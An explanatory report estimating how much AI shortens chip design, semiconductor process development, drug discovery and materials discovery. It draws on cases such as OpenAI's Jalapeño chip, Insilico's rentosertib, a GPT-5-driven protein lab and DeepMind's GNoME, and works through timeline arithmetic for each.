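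Verkor calls this last objection specious, and its second paper, from May 2026, largely answers it. In March, Google had announced a new method of compressing the working memory of language models, and the team knew of no hardware for it. In about 80 hours, the new version of the agent designed an accelerator for the method with more than 5,000 arithmetic units. The agent also found and fixed an error in its own circuit for calculating exponentials. This is much stronger evidence that agents can do original design work.

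The accelerator is still some way from being a product. The team told the agent not to handle any error conditions, which a commercial chip must handle. They tested it only on very short texts of 64 tokens (pieces of words) because they lacked servers. Verification and timing used the most computing, just as they take the most effort in human teams. The main bottleneck was the time people needed to review the work. Other developers report similar speeds. According to *Redwood* (2026), an AI system built by Architect Labs took under two weeks to produce an AI accelerator, including its tests and proofs, from a specification by two human architects.

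Verkor expects that teams with such agents will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. But elsewhere in the same paper, it gives 18 to 36 months as the time to bring a chip to market, which includes manufacturing and testing. If a chip took 18 months to design and the first chips took another six to make and test, designing it six times faster would cut the total from 24 months to nine, making the whole project about 2.7 times faster. The agents would also have to handle designs thousands of times larger. Verkor says that its agent fixed faults in a much more complex processor without special difficulty, but that it needs guidance from experienced architects on such designs.

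### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño, the AI chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom, is the best evidence so far from a large commercial design. OpenAI (2026) said the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believed was the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip. In the same announcement, OpenAI also gave nine months as the time "from design to production", which is far too short if production means making chips in quantity.

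Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give a longer timeline:

| Date | Event | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI begins hiring the team and starts design work | 0 |
| November 2025 | Tape-out | About 16 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes results from working chips | About 25 |
| Late 2027 | Factories deliver most of the planned output | About 41 |

If both counts are right, OpenAI's nine-month design phase began early in 2025, after more than half a year of preparation. OpenAI plans to install the first chips by the end of 2026, but most will come a year later. Suppose the design phase would have taken 18 months without AI. The path from the first hiring to volume production would then have taken 50 months instead of 41, so AI made it about 1.2 times faster.

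AI probably deserves only part of the credit. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI helped the team explore possible designs, shorten the rounds of design and verification, and improve the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI also told Shan and colleagues that AI had helped reduce the area of the matrix engine by 10% and of another group of arithmetic circuits by 8%. Smaller blocks leave room for more computing power on the same chip. But these figures cover only two kinds of block on the chip, and OpenAI did not fully specify the conditions of the comparison.

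Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design. They also mention that OpenAI spent heavily, made pragmatic choices and hired an exceptionally strong team. Broadcom contributed long experience in turning designs into silicon, and the designers started from scratch, so they didn't have to stay compatible with older products. Any of these factors could have saved months, and there is no comparable project without AI from which to estimate how many.

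Jalapeño doesn't seem to be a weak chip despite its rapid development. In benchmark runs at OpenAI's laboratory, some of which Shan and colleagues watched, it did more work per unit of power than Nvidia's Blackwell systems. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, and Jalapeño was about level with it on cost.

The models that helped with the design are now at least a year old, so a team starting today might gain more. OpenAI's account suggests that AI has since become most useful after tape-out, when engineers write software for the new chip. Within two months, the company used its latest models to make three AI models run well on Jalapeño, none of which its original plans had covered. AI-written code for selected parts of one of these models ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than code by human experts. Writing such software used to delay the use of new AI chips even after the factory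 had delivered them.

### What the tool vendors claim

Most chip companies will get AI through the EDA software they already use. The three big vendors, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all sell or plan to sell agents. Downing (2026) reports in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that Synopsys is due to release Autopilot, a set of seven specialised agents, by the end of 2026. Synopsys is also working with OpenAI on a model that can operate EDA tools, according to Uko (2026) in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*.

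Companies often advertise gains in something other than design time. Cadence says its new Maestro models give results of up to 30% higher quality than a general-purpose model and use tokens up to five times more efficiently, which would lower the cost of running the AI (Downing, 2026, *Cadence reveals Maestro, fine-tuned AI models*). These figures are maximums, so typical customers will see less. By contrast, the chief product officer of the start-up Cognichip says that automating labour-intensive tasks can cut design time from months to days (Tom's Hardware, *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*).

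A whole project will probably speed up less, because AI agents don't make the simulations themselves run faster. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) points out that the new agents all depend on older tools. An agent can start the next simulation overnight and read the results at once, which saves the hours that engineers spend asleep or on other work. Faster computers can shorten the simulations. Nvidia says that two widely used verification programs run 1.5 times faster on its new processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If such programs accounted for half of a project's time, this would make the project 1.2 times faster.

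Customers and researchers cannot easily publish tests of these products, because standard licences for EDA software forbid public comparisons. This is why Goldie and colleagues do not name the two programs that AlphaChip beat. Cheng and colleagues needed Cadence's permission to publish the scripts they used to run its tools. Surveys offer only indirect evidence. According to Siemens EDA's survey, AI is already common in verification, yet fewer custom chips are ready for production at the first attempt than two years earlier. The difficulty of designing chips may have grown faster than the tools improved, in which case AI could be saving a lot of work without making projects any shorter.

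## Can AI speed up chip manufacturing?

A chip designer can test most ideas in software, but an engineer who develops a manufacturing process has to test them on silicon. A process is a long sequence of operations that a factory can use to make thousands of different chips. The industry names each generation of processes after a length, such as "2-nanometre", but these lengths no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

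### Experiments on wafers

Machines in a chip factory repeatedly coat the wafer with thin films, print patterns on them, etch away what isn't needed and clean the surface. According to slides from Applied Materials, one of the largest makers of chipmaking machines, the number of steps roughly tripled between the 65-nanometre and 5-nanometre generations, and one factory uses more than 500 machines. Each step has a recipe that sets the gas flow, pressure, temperature, power and time.

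An engineer who changes a recipe can check some results immediately, such as the depth of a trench. To find out whether the transistors work better, the engineer may have to wait weeks or months for the wafer to go through the remaining steps. If a full pass takes three months, a team gets four research cycles a year, even if it tests many settings side by side.

The team also has to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, 37% survive all of them. At 99.99% per step, 90% survive. Engineers therefore have to distinguish a step that ruins one chip in 1,000 from one that ruins one in 10,000, which requires results from many wafers.

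### Printing with light

The hardest machines to build are those for lithography, which print the circuit patterns. They project light from a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest pattern they can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light:

$$R = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

*R* is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor *k₁* depends on the rest of the process and can't go below 0.25. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The best, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer and reach an *NA* of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and with an *NA* of 0.33 their limit is about 10 nanometres.

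A factory without EUV can still print finer patterns by splitting one layer into several exposures (multipatterning). This adds steps, and each exposure has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which cost around $250 million each. The machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, producing a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius that emits extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light (Reuters, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

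### Faster calculations, some of them with AI

Applied Materials (2026), which works with Nvidia on simulating materials, gives the most precise figures for faster process research. Before its engineers put a new insulator into a transistor, they use a standard method called density functional theory to calculate how the insulator's atoms and electrons will behave. A typical run used to take five days on 64 processor cores and now takes two hours on one Nvidia graphics processor. Next, the engineers need a chemical reaction that deposits the material evenly on a wafer without too much heat or too many impurities. Searching through about 15,000 possible reaction paths used to take a week and a half on 400 cores and now takes five hours.

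Neither gain comes from AI. Nvidia rewrote conventional physics calculations for its graphics processors, and the comparison is between very different amounts of computing hardware. The time saved is also limited. Each run of the first kind saves a little under five days, so a project that needed fifty of them in succession would save about eight months of the 10 to 15 years that, according to Applied Materials, it usually takes to get from research to volume production. A team could instead use the extra speed to examine more candidates, which might lead to a better material but wouldn't deliver it sooner.

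AI does take over part of the calculation in another method, density functional theory. Researchers train a model on the results of this method, and the model predicts the forces between atoms with far less computation. A session description for the trade fair SEMICON Taiwan lists the chip manufacturer TSMC among the companies building on Nvidia's version and advertises simulation cycles of days instead of months. This is a vendor's claim about simulations, and wafer experiments still have to follow.

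AI can also help to tune recipes. According to NVIDIA, Applied Materials feeds the results of physical simulations into PhysicsNeMo, software for building AI models that imitate such simulations. Once the model is trained, engineers can use it to try thousands of settings in the time the simulation needs for one. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik et al., 2023), a study mostly by researchers at the equipment maker Lam Research, had engineers and algorithms compete to develop an etching recipe on a simulated machine, with a price for every experiment. The engineers did better at the start, when there was little data, and the algorithms did better at the final fine-tuning. Letting an expert begin and an algorithm finish halved the cost of reaching the target. The study measured cost rather than time and involved a single step of the manufacturing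 process.

Nvidia's figures for computational lithography show how much of the speedup comes from faster hardware and how much from AI. Light blurs the tiny patterns printed on chips, so engineers distort the shapes on the mask to compensate. Calculating the distortions for one mask could take two weeks. Nvidia said in 2023 that its graphics processors made the calculation about 40 times faster, and in 2024 that a generative AI method had doubled the speed again. A company that has to correct a mask can save most of those two weeks, but its new wafers will still spend months in the factory.

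The last use of AI is in running the factory. Applied Materials estimates in its slides that the machines in one plant record about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of sensor data a year, far more than engineers could read. The company builds virtual copies of whole factories, in which its teams look for bottlenecks and adjust process control before anyone changes the real plant. This could raise yields sooner, but the company gives no figure for the time saved.

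### Applied Materials' EPIC centre

On 12 October 2026 Applied Materials opened a research centre called EPIC in Sunnyvale, California, where engineers from TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will work alongside its own. The company expects its investment there to reach $5 billion over time (Evertiq, *Applied Materials opens $5 billion EPIC Center in Silicon Valley*, 2026). According to the company, the centre is meant to bring new chip architectures from concept to commercial use in as little as six years, down from 10–12 (Oreskovic, *The AI boom is sending Silicon Valley back to the future*, 2026).

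Before EPIC opened, Applied Materials said it would shorten the path from early research to full-scale manufacturing "by as much as half", but gave no number of years. *應材斥資 50 億美元設矽谷研發中心 攜手台積電加速 AI 晶片創新* ("Applied Materials spends $5 billion on a Silicon Valley research centre"; Ho, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, has also named a lower goal of at least 30%. A 30% cut would turn 10–12 years into about seven to eight and a half. How long the path takes now is also uncertain. If it takes 15 years, the upper end of the company's March estimate, halving it would leave seven and a half.

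Applied Materials expects its EPIC Center to save time mostly by having research groups work in parallel. In *Accelerating AI innovation at the EPIC Center*, the company compares ordinary chip research to a relay. One group studies materials, a second develops machines and processes, and a third assembles everything on a pilot line. Each handoff adds delay. At EPIC, the groups are meant to work at the same time in one building. The company does not name any AI tool when explaining these time savings.

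Overlapping the stages could save years even without AI. Suppose the three stages take four, four and three years, 11 in total. If each stage starts when the previous one is half finished, the project takes seven years, even though no stage is faster. That 36% cut is enough to meet Dickerson's goal. To reach six years, every stage would also have to be about 14% shorter, which AI could plausibly achieve. Better simulations could also make it less risky to start a stage early.

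All these figures are goals. A technology that entered EPIC at its opening and took six years would reach factories in late 2032.

### China's attempt to build its own machines

China is the best available test of the limits on how much intelligence and money can speed up chip manufacturing. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of the country, so it has to develop its own. It has thousands of engineers, generous state funding and capable AI models made by Chinese companies.

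In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early in 2025. The machine filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made any working chips. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported in August that the machine had still not exposed a wafer. The table combines figures from both reports.

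| | China | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| First EUV prototype | 2025 | 2001 |
| First chips | Goal 2028, more likely 2030 | 2019 (commercial) |
| Power of the EUV light | About 100 watts, in a university laboratory | About 600 watts |
| Immersion DUV machines per year | About 5 (2026) | About 130 |

ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, and China hopes to get from prototype to working chips in three to five years. If it succeeds, it will be mostly because of people who already knew how ASML's machine works. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers. The project also salvages parts from old ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them.

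Reuters does not mention AI as a cause of the progress. The project is secret, so its engineers may well use AI for simulations or control software without outsiders knowing. But the main obstacle is obtaining optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. AI might suggest a better way to polish a mirror, but engineers would still have to make and measure the mirror.

Newer announcements do little to change this. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source with just over 15 watts of power and 90% Chinese components. The company expects commercialisation to take another three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build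 a commercially viable EUV machine within the next decade. This is compatible with the 2030 date, since a prototype can make a few working chips long before a factory can rely on it. Jo's interviewees also suspect that Chinese developers publicise prototypes partly to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless.

China is further along with DUV. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the state-owned company Aishengna has delivered its first five immersion machines, which factories are now testing. Tom's Hardware mentions that an earlier version has been compared with a model ASML introduced in 2008. Even these machines depend on imports. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that many critical components come from Japan and that the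 flagship model uses lenses Zeiss sells only to ASML. Chinese factories bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. The share was above 40% for etching and thin films but only 18% for lithography.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, produces advanced chips on DUV machines it bought from ASML. Its most advanced process, N+3, which Huawei uses for the Kirin 9030 phone processor, relies on multipatterning. This technique lets SMIC make finer features without EUV than a single DUV exposure would allow, but it adds steps and more chances for error.

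Huawei is trying to get more out of these older machines through design. In October 2026, Richard Yu, who heads its consumer business, acknowledged that China still relies on DUV and confirmed that work on Chinese EUV lithography is under way (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) describes LogicFolding, an approach Huawei promotes for its new Mate 90 phones. Engineers spread a circuit over several layers to shorten the wires between its parts, instead of making the transistors smaller. The delay in a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance. Halving the length therefore cuts the delay to a quarter, although the gain is smaller in long wires that already contain amplifiers.

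Yu presented LogicFolding as system engineering and did not attribute it to AI. But arranging circuits and wires is the kind of work AI design tools already do, so AI may help China more in working around its lack of EUV machines than in building them.

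## How much faster does AI make biotechnology and drug development?

Companies that use AI heavily can now choose a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months instead of the usual two and a half to four years. The candidate then has to pass the same animal studies and clinical trials as any other. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked in November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

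### Finding a target and a molecule

Most drugs attach to their target protein, so chemists want to know its shape. Researchers used to find it by growing crystals of the protein and studying them with X-rays, which could take months or years. AI models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids (its building blocks), often within minutes. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a predicted structure can be enough for a drug programme if the protein mostly keeps one shape and a drug can bind to it. Many proteins change shape when a molecule attaches, so chemists still make crystals of the two together.

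Generative chemistry shortens the search for a drug molecule. In a conventional search, robots test a large library of existing molecules on the target, and chemists then spend years making variants of the best ones. A generative model instead proposes new molecules that should fit the target. Other models estimate whether each would dissolve, last long enough in the body and avoid harming the liver, and chemists make only the most promising ones. Insilico Medicine (2026), a well-known company in the field, says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme, while a conventional programme can need thousands.

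Some drugs, such as antibodies, are proteins. Researchers usually find them by immunising animals or by screening huge collections of random variants. In AI protein design, one model generates a shape that would bind to the target, another selects amino acids that should fold into that shape, and a structure-prediction model checks the result. A laboratory still has to produce the designs to see which ones bind.

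A molecule that binds its target perfectly is useless if that target has little to do with the disease. AI can also help choose the target, but only a trial in patients can show whether the choice was right.

### Rentosertib

Insilico used AI to find both the drug rentosertib and its biological target. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and the approved drugs only slow the decline.

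To find a target, Insilico's software combined data from diseased tissue with scientific papers, patents and maps of how proteins interact. Part of its training was to predict promising targets from data that stopped at a fixed date, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. The software's top choice was TNIK, an enzyme that passes signals inside cells. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but blocking it to treat fibrosis was a new idea.

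A second program then designed the molecule. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the program generated candidates that would bond with one amino acid of TNIK and fill a deep pocket next to it. The chemists also relied on a crystal structure of TNIK, so even this stage still needed some laboratory work.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that it took roughly 18 months to get from target discovery to the drug candidate. Insilico's own figure for the usual time is two and a half to four years, so the task speed-up would be 1.7 to 2.7, but nobody has run the same programme without AI. The first human trials came within 30 months. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives this as the time to the end of the first safety trials,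 while Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives it as the time to "clinical testing", which could also mean their start.

The first evidence that the drug might work came from a phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, at 22 sites in China. Seventeen patients took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. After 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could blow out after a deep breath had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fallen by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6).

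The difference between the two groups is about 119 mL, but it is very uncertain because the trial had so few patients. The range calculated from the two intervals runs from about 10 mL in favour of the placebo to about 250 mL in favour of rentosertib. The trial was mainly meant to check safety and was too small to prove a benefit.

Rentosertib's effect, if real, is large. *Efficacy and safety of nintedanib in patients with advanced idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports that patients lost 102.8 mL in 24 weeks on a placebo and 52.3 mL on nintedanib, one of the approved drugs. Nintedanib therefore preserved about 50 mL, less than half of rentosertib's apparent effect, in twice the time. However, very large effects in small trials usually shrink in bigger ones.

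Twelve weeks is also a short time for a disease that develops over years. In *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype*, the higher dose of a drug for similar diseases slowed the loss of lung capacity until week 10, but by week 26 the patients on that dose had lost about 158 mL, compared with 64 mL in the control group. Rentosertib may also have worse side effects than the company's summary suggests. Insilico describes the safety profile as manageable, but AJMC reports serious adverse events in seven of the 18 patients on the top dose and three of the 17 on the placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

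Insilico announced the start of phase 3 in July 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, long enough to detect a reversal like pamufetinib's. The table combines the steps so far with the company's plan, as reported by Proffitt (2026) in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The date of the first phase 3 patient comes from Insilico Medicine (2026).

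| Date | Event | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies the target | 0 |
| 2021 | It chooses the candidate | About 18 |
| 2022 | The first safety trials end | About 30 |
| June 2023 | Phase 2a starts recruiting | 42 |
| August 2024 | The last patient completes phase 2a | 56 |
| September 2026 | The first patient in phase 3 takes the drug | 81 |
| November 2028 | Recruitment ends (planned) | 107 |
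| December 2029 | First results (planned) | 120 |
| September 2030 | Approval (planned) | 129 |

If everything goes to plan, the programme will have taken almost 11 years (129 months). That is probably somewhat faster than average, since the 10.5 years that RAPS cites only count from the start of phase 1. If Insilico had needed the usual two and a half to four years to find its candidate, the total would have been 141 to 159 months. AI has therefore made the whole programme about 1.1 to 1.2 times faster. The 25 months between the end of phase 2a and the first phase 3 patient were longer than the whole search for the target and the molecule. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that AI greatly speeds up the work up to choosing a candidate, but that after that the company moves at the same pace as everyone else.

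Faster search has increased the number of drug candidates more than the number that reach late-stage trials. Insilico has chosen 31 candidates, 13 of which have permission for human trials, but only rentosertib has reached phase 3.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. Its owner, Takeda, reported success in phase 3 in December 2025. According to AJMC (2026), 52% to 61% of patients improved by at least 90% on the standard severity score, and about 25% to 33% had completely clear skin. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% of those on Sotyktu. The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review and should decide by mid-March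 2027.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI-discovered drug, but AIAIAI.FYI points out that this label is disputed. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, which uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. This simulation is closer to the conventional calculations that Applied Materials runs for new chip materials than to a model that learns from data. AI also didn't find the drug's target, which was already known from Sotyktu, a drug on sale since 2022. Zasocitinib is therefore strong evidence that computation can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but no evidence that AI can find new targets.

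### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) made the first count of successes and failures among drugs in the pipelines of biotechnology companies built around AI. The count covered about two dozen molecules, according to ProMarket. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives newer figures from IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them. The last row of the table repeats Sertkaya and Berger's averages for all drugs.

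| Group of drugs | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered (2024 analysis) | 80–90% | About 40% | No record yet |
| AI-enabled, small companies (2026) | 75% | Level with similar companies | Too few to analyse |
| All drugs | 60.2% | 35.9% | 65.5% |

The two analyses cover different companies and periods, so the drop from 80–90% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that AI-discovered drugs have become worse. IQVIA's comparison is fairer because it compares AI-enabled programmes with others at companies of the same kind and size. Both analyses use small samples. If four out of ten drugs pass phase 2, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

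A high pass rate in phase 1 could also mean that companies push weak drugs forward. Roland argues against this because such drugs would fail in phase 2, and the phase 2 pass rate would fall below that of other companies. It hasn't, although a small sample could hide a moderate drop.

AI probably helps more in phase 1 than in phase 2 because phase 1 mainly tests the molecule. Chemists have measured the toxicity and solubility of many molecules, and models can learn from the results. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and there is far less data on that. Most of the programmes in IQVIA's analysis used AI to design a molecule for an already known target, and fewer used it to find the target. The phase 2 figures are therefore weak evidence about AI's ability to choose targets.

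Yet better choices would help most in phase 2. By Sertkaya and Berger's averages, 12.5% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. A phase 1 pass rate of 85% would raise this to 17.7%, but companies would still have to run about 4.8 phase 2 trials for each approved drug, because the extra candidates would fail there at the usual rate. A phase 2 pass rate of 50% would cut the number of trials to 3.5. Phase 2 also has more room for improvement. If every drug passed it, the share that reached the market would rise 2.8-fold, compared with 1.7-fold if every drug passed phase 1.

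### GPT-5 in the laboratory

AI can also speed up the experiments that come before the trials. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI connected GPT-5, a language model released in August 2025, to a robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how the model searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. To make proteins this way, researchers break open bacteria, collect the liquid containing the cells' machinery (the lysate), and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to guess.

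GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and a program rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots then filled plastic plates that each had 384 wells, testing 78 mixtures four times on each plate. They let the reactions run, usually for 20 hours, and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein had formed. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested almost 30,000 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates contained fundamental design errors.

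People contributed a lot to this result. Before the fourth round, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the lysate, and the researchers gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Performance then rose sharply, but the effects of these changes can't be separated. Lysate and DNA also accounted for over 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and the laboratory's protocol set smaller amounts of both. Judging by the published costs, most of the saving per litre came from these smaller amounts, although GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that gave a high yield with them.

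The new mixtures may also work less well for other proteins. When the researchers used one mixture to make 12 other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine, and a standard laboratory test detected only six. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges this limit and adds that experienced operators still had to improve protocols and handle the ingredients.

Smith and colleagues believe they could not have worked at this scale and speed without the autonomous laboratory. But they had no human team try the same task, so they did not measure how much faster the laboratory was. One research cycle took about a month on average, although most reactions took less than a day. The last three rounds took two months in total. The laboratory gained its speed mainly by testing thousands of mixtures in each round. Cheaper protein production would make it easier for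 drug developers to test the many candidates that protein-design models propose before the first clinical trial.

### What could shorten the trials?

Trials have not become faster on average since companies adopted AI. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an IQVIA executive, reports that clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024.

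Some of this time is idle time between trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) put these gaps at 32 months per programme in 2022 and 17 months in 2024. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). AI could help a company analyse results sooner, prepare documents for the regulator and plan the next trial before the current one ends. It can't shorten every gap, because a company may also be waiting for money or for a regulator's reply.

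Recruitment is the other large opportunity. Software can search medical records for suitable patients and suggest which hospitals are likely to find them. In the phase 2a trial of rentosertib, 22 sites recruited 71 patients in nine months, or about 0.36 patients per site per month. The phase 3 plan allows 26 months for about 50 sites to recruit 320 patients, or only 0.25 per site per month. At the phase 2a rate, recruitment would take 18 months.

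If Insilico had started phase 3 six months after phase 2a instead of 25 months after, and could recruit its patients in 13 months instead of 26, approval would come in early 2028, 32 months sooner than planned. Finding the target and the molecule instantly would have saved only 18 months.

A more effective drug can also make a trial smaller. For a trial that compares the averages of two equal groups, statisticians often estimate the number of patients needed in each group as:

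$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ measures how much results vary from patient to patient, and δ is the difference that the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting. If the drug works twice as well, δ doubles and the trial needs only a quarter of the patients. AI could increase δ by designing better drugs or by picking out the patients most likely to respond. In rentosertib's phase 2a trial, patients with a larger fall in COL1A1, a blood marker of scarring, tended to gain more lung capacity. Insilico hopes to use this marker to predict who will benefit, but the fall appears only after treatment has begun, so it can't yet guide the choice of patients for a trial.

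Safety testing limits how small a trial can be. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A stronger drug or a better-designed molecule doesn't change this number. A model that reliably predicted rare side effects might persuade regulators to accept fewer patients, but no current model can reliably predict those that nobody has seen before.

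Trials also have to run long enough to show whether a treatment works. Takeda could compare zasocitinib with Sotyktu after 16 weeks because skin heals quickly, but it followed patients to week 60 to see whether the benefit lasted. Lungs scar slowly, so Insilico has to treat each phase 3 patient for a year, however quickly it recruits them.

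## Does AI find useful materials faster?

AI has made it much faster to predict new materials and somewhat faster to make and tune them in the laboratory, but there is little evidence so far that useful materials reach the market sooner. To bring a material to market, researchers have to predict that it is stable, make it, show that it has a useful property and learn to produce it at scale. The best-known AI results are predictions of stability.

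### Predicting stable crystals

A crystal is stable if it can't lower its energy by splitting into other compounds. Suppose a compound of elements A and B in equal parts has an energy of −0.50 electronvolts (eV) per atom, while an equal mixture of A₃B and AB₃ has −0.52 eV. The compound's energy is 0.02 eV per atom higher, so it should split into A₃B and AB₃. The convex hull is the lowest energy that any compound or mixture can reach for each ratio of elements, and researchers count a compound on the hull as stable.

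*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, the Google DeepMind model that proposed 2.2 million new crystals. The team's software generated over a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated the energy of each and picked the promising ones. The team then checked these with density functional theory, a slower physics calculation, and trained the network on the results. After six rounds, over 80% of the structures the network picked passed the check, up from less than 6% at the start.

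GNoME's 2.2 million structures were all stable relative to the crystals in earlier databases, but only 381,000 were still stable once the new structures were included in the comparison. Researchers had previously found about 48,000 stable crystals. According to Zhan, the GNoME team compared the gain to almost 800 years of accumulated knowledge.

This is an enormous speed-up, but only of a calculation. The best evidence that the predictions describe real substances is that 736 of them match crystals other researchers had made independently. These matches don't give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the other predicted substances.

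In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed the published predictions as experimental chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three of new, credible and useful. Their main objection is that the calculation gives every element its own fixed positions in the crystal, while in a hot furnace similar elements such as zirconium and hafnium usually mix at random over the same positions. A supposedly new compound may therefore only be a variant of a known one. They picked ten entries at random and found a known counterpart for each. About 11% of the entries also contain radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which rules them out for nearly all products.

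Ten entries are a small sample, so as many as a quarter of the predictions could still lack a known counterpart. 404 Media reports that the two chemists themselves expect some of the predictions to be strikingly new compounds. Google DeepMind replied that it stood by "all claims" in the paper, according to Silicon Republic. That reply doesn't answer the objection about order, which has turned out to matter a great deal in the laboratory.

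### Making them

The GNoME paper appeared together with *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), which describes A-Lab, a self-driving lab in Berkeley that tried to make predicted compounds without human help. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five mixtures of ingredients, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. The scattering pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged, so software could use it to estimate how much of the target had formed. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program looked for ingredients that would avoid unwanted reactions.

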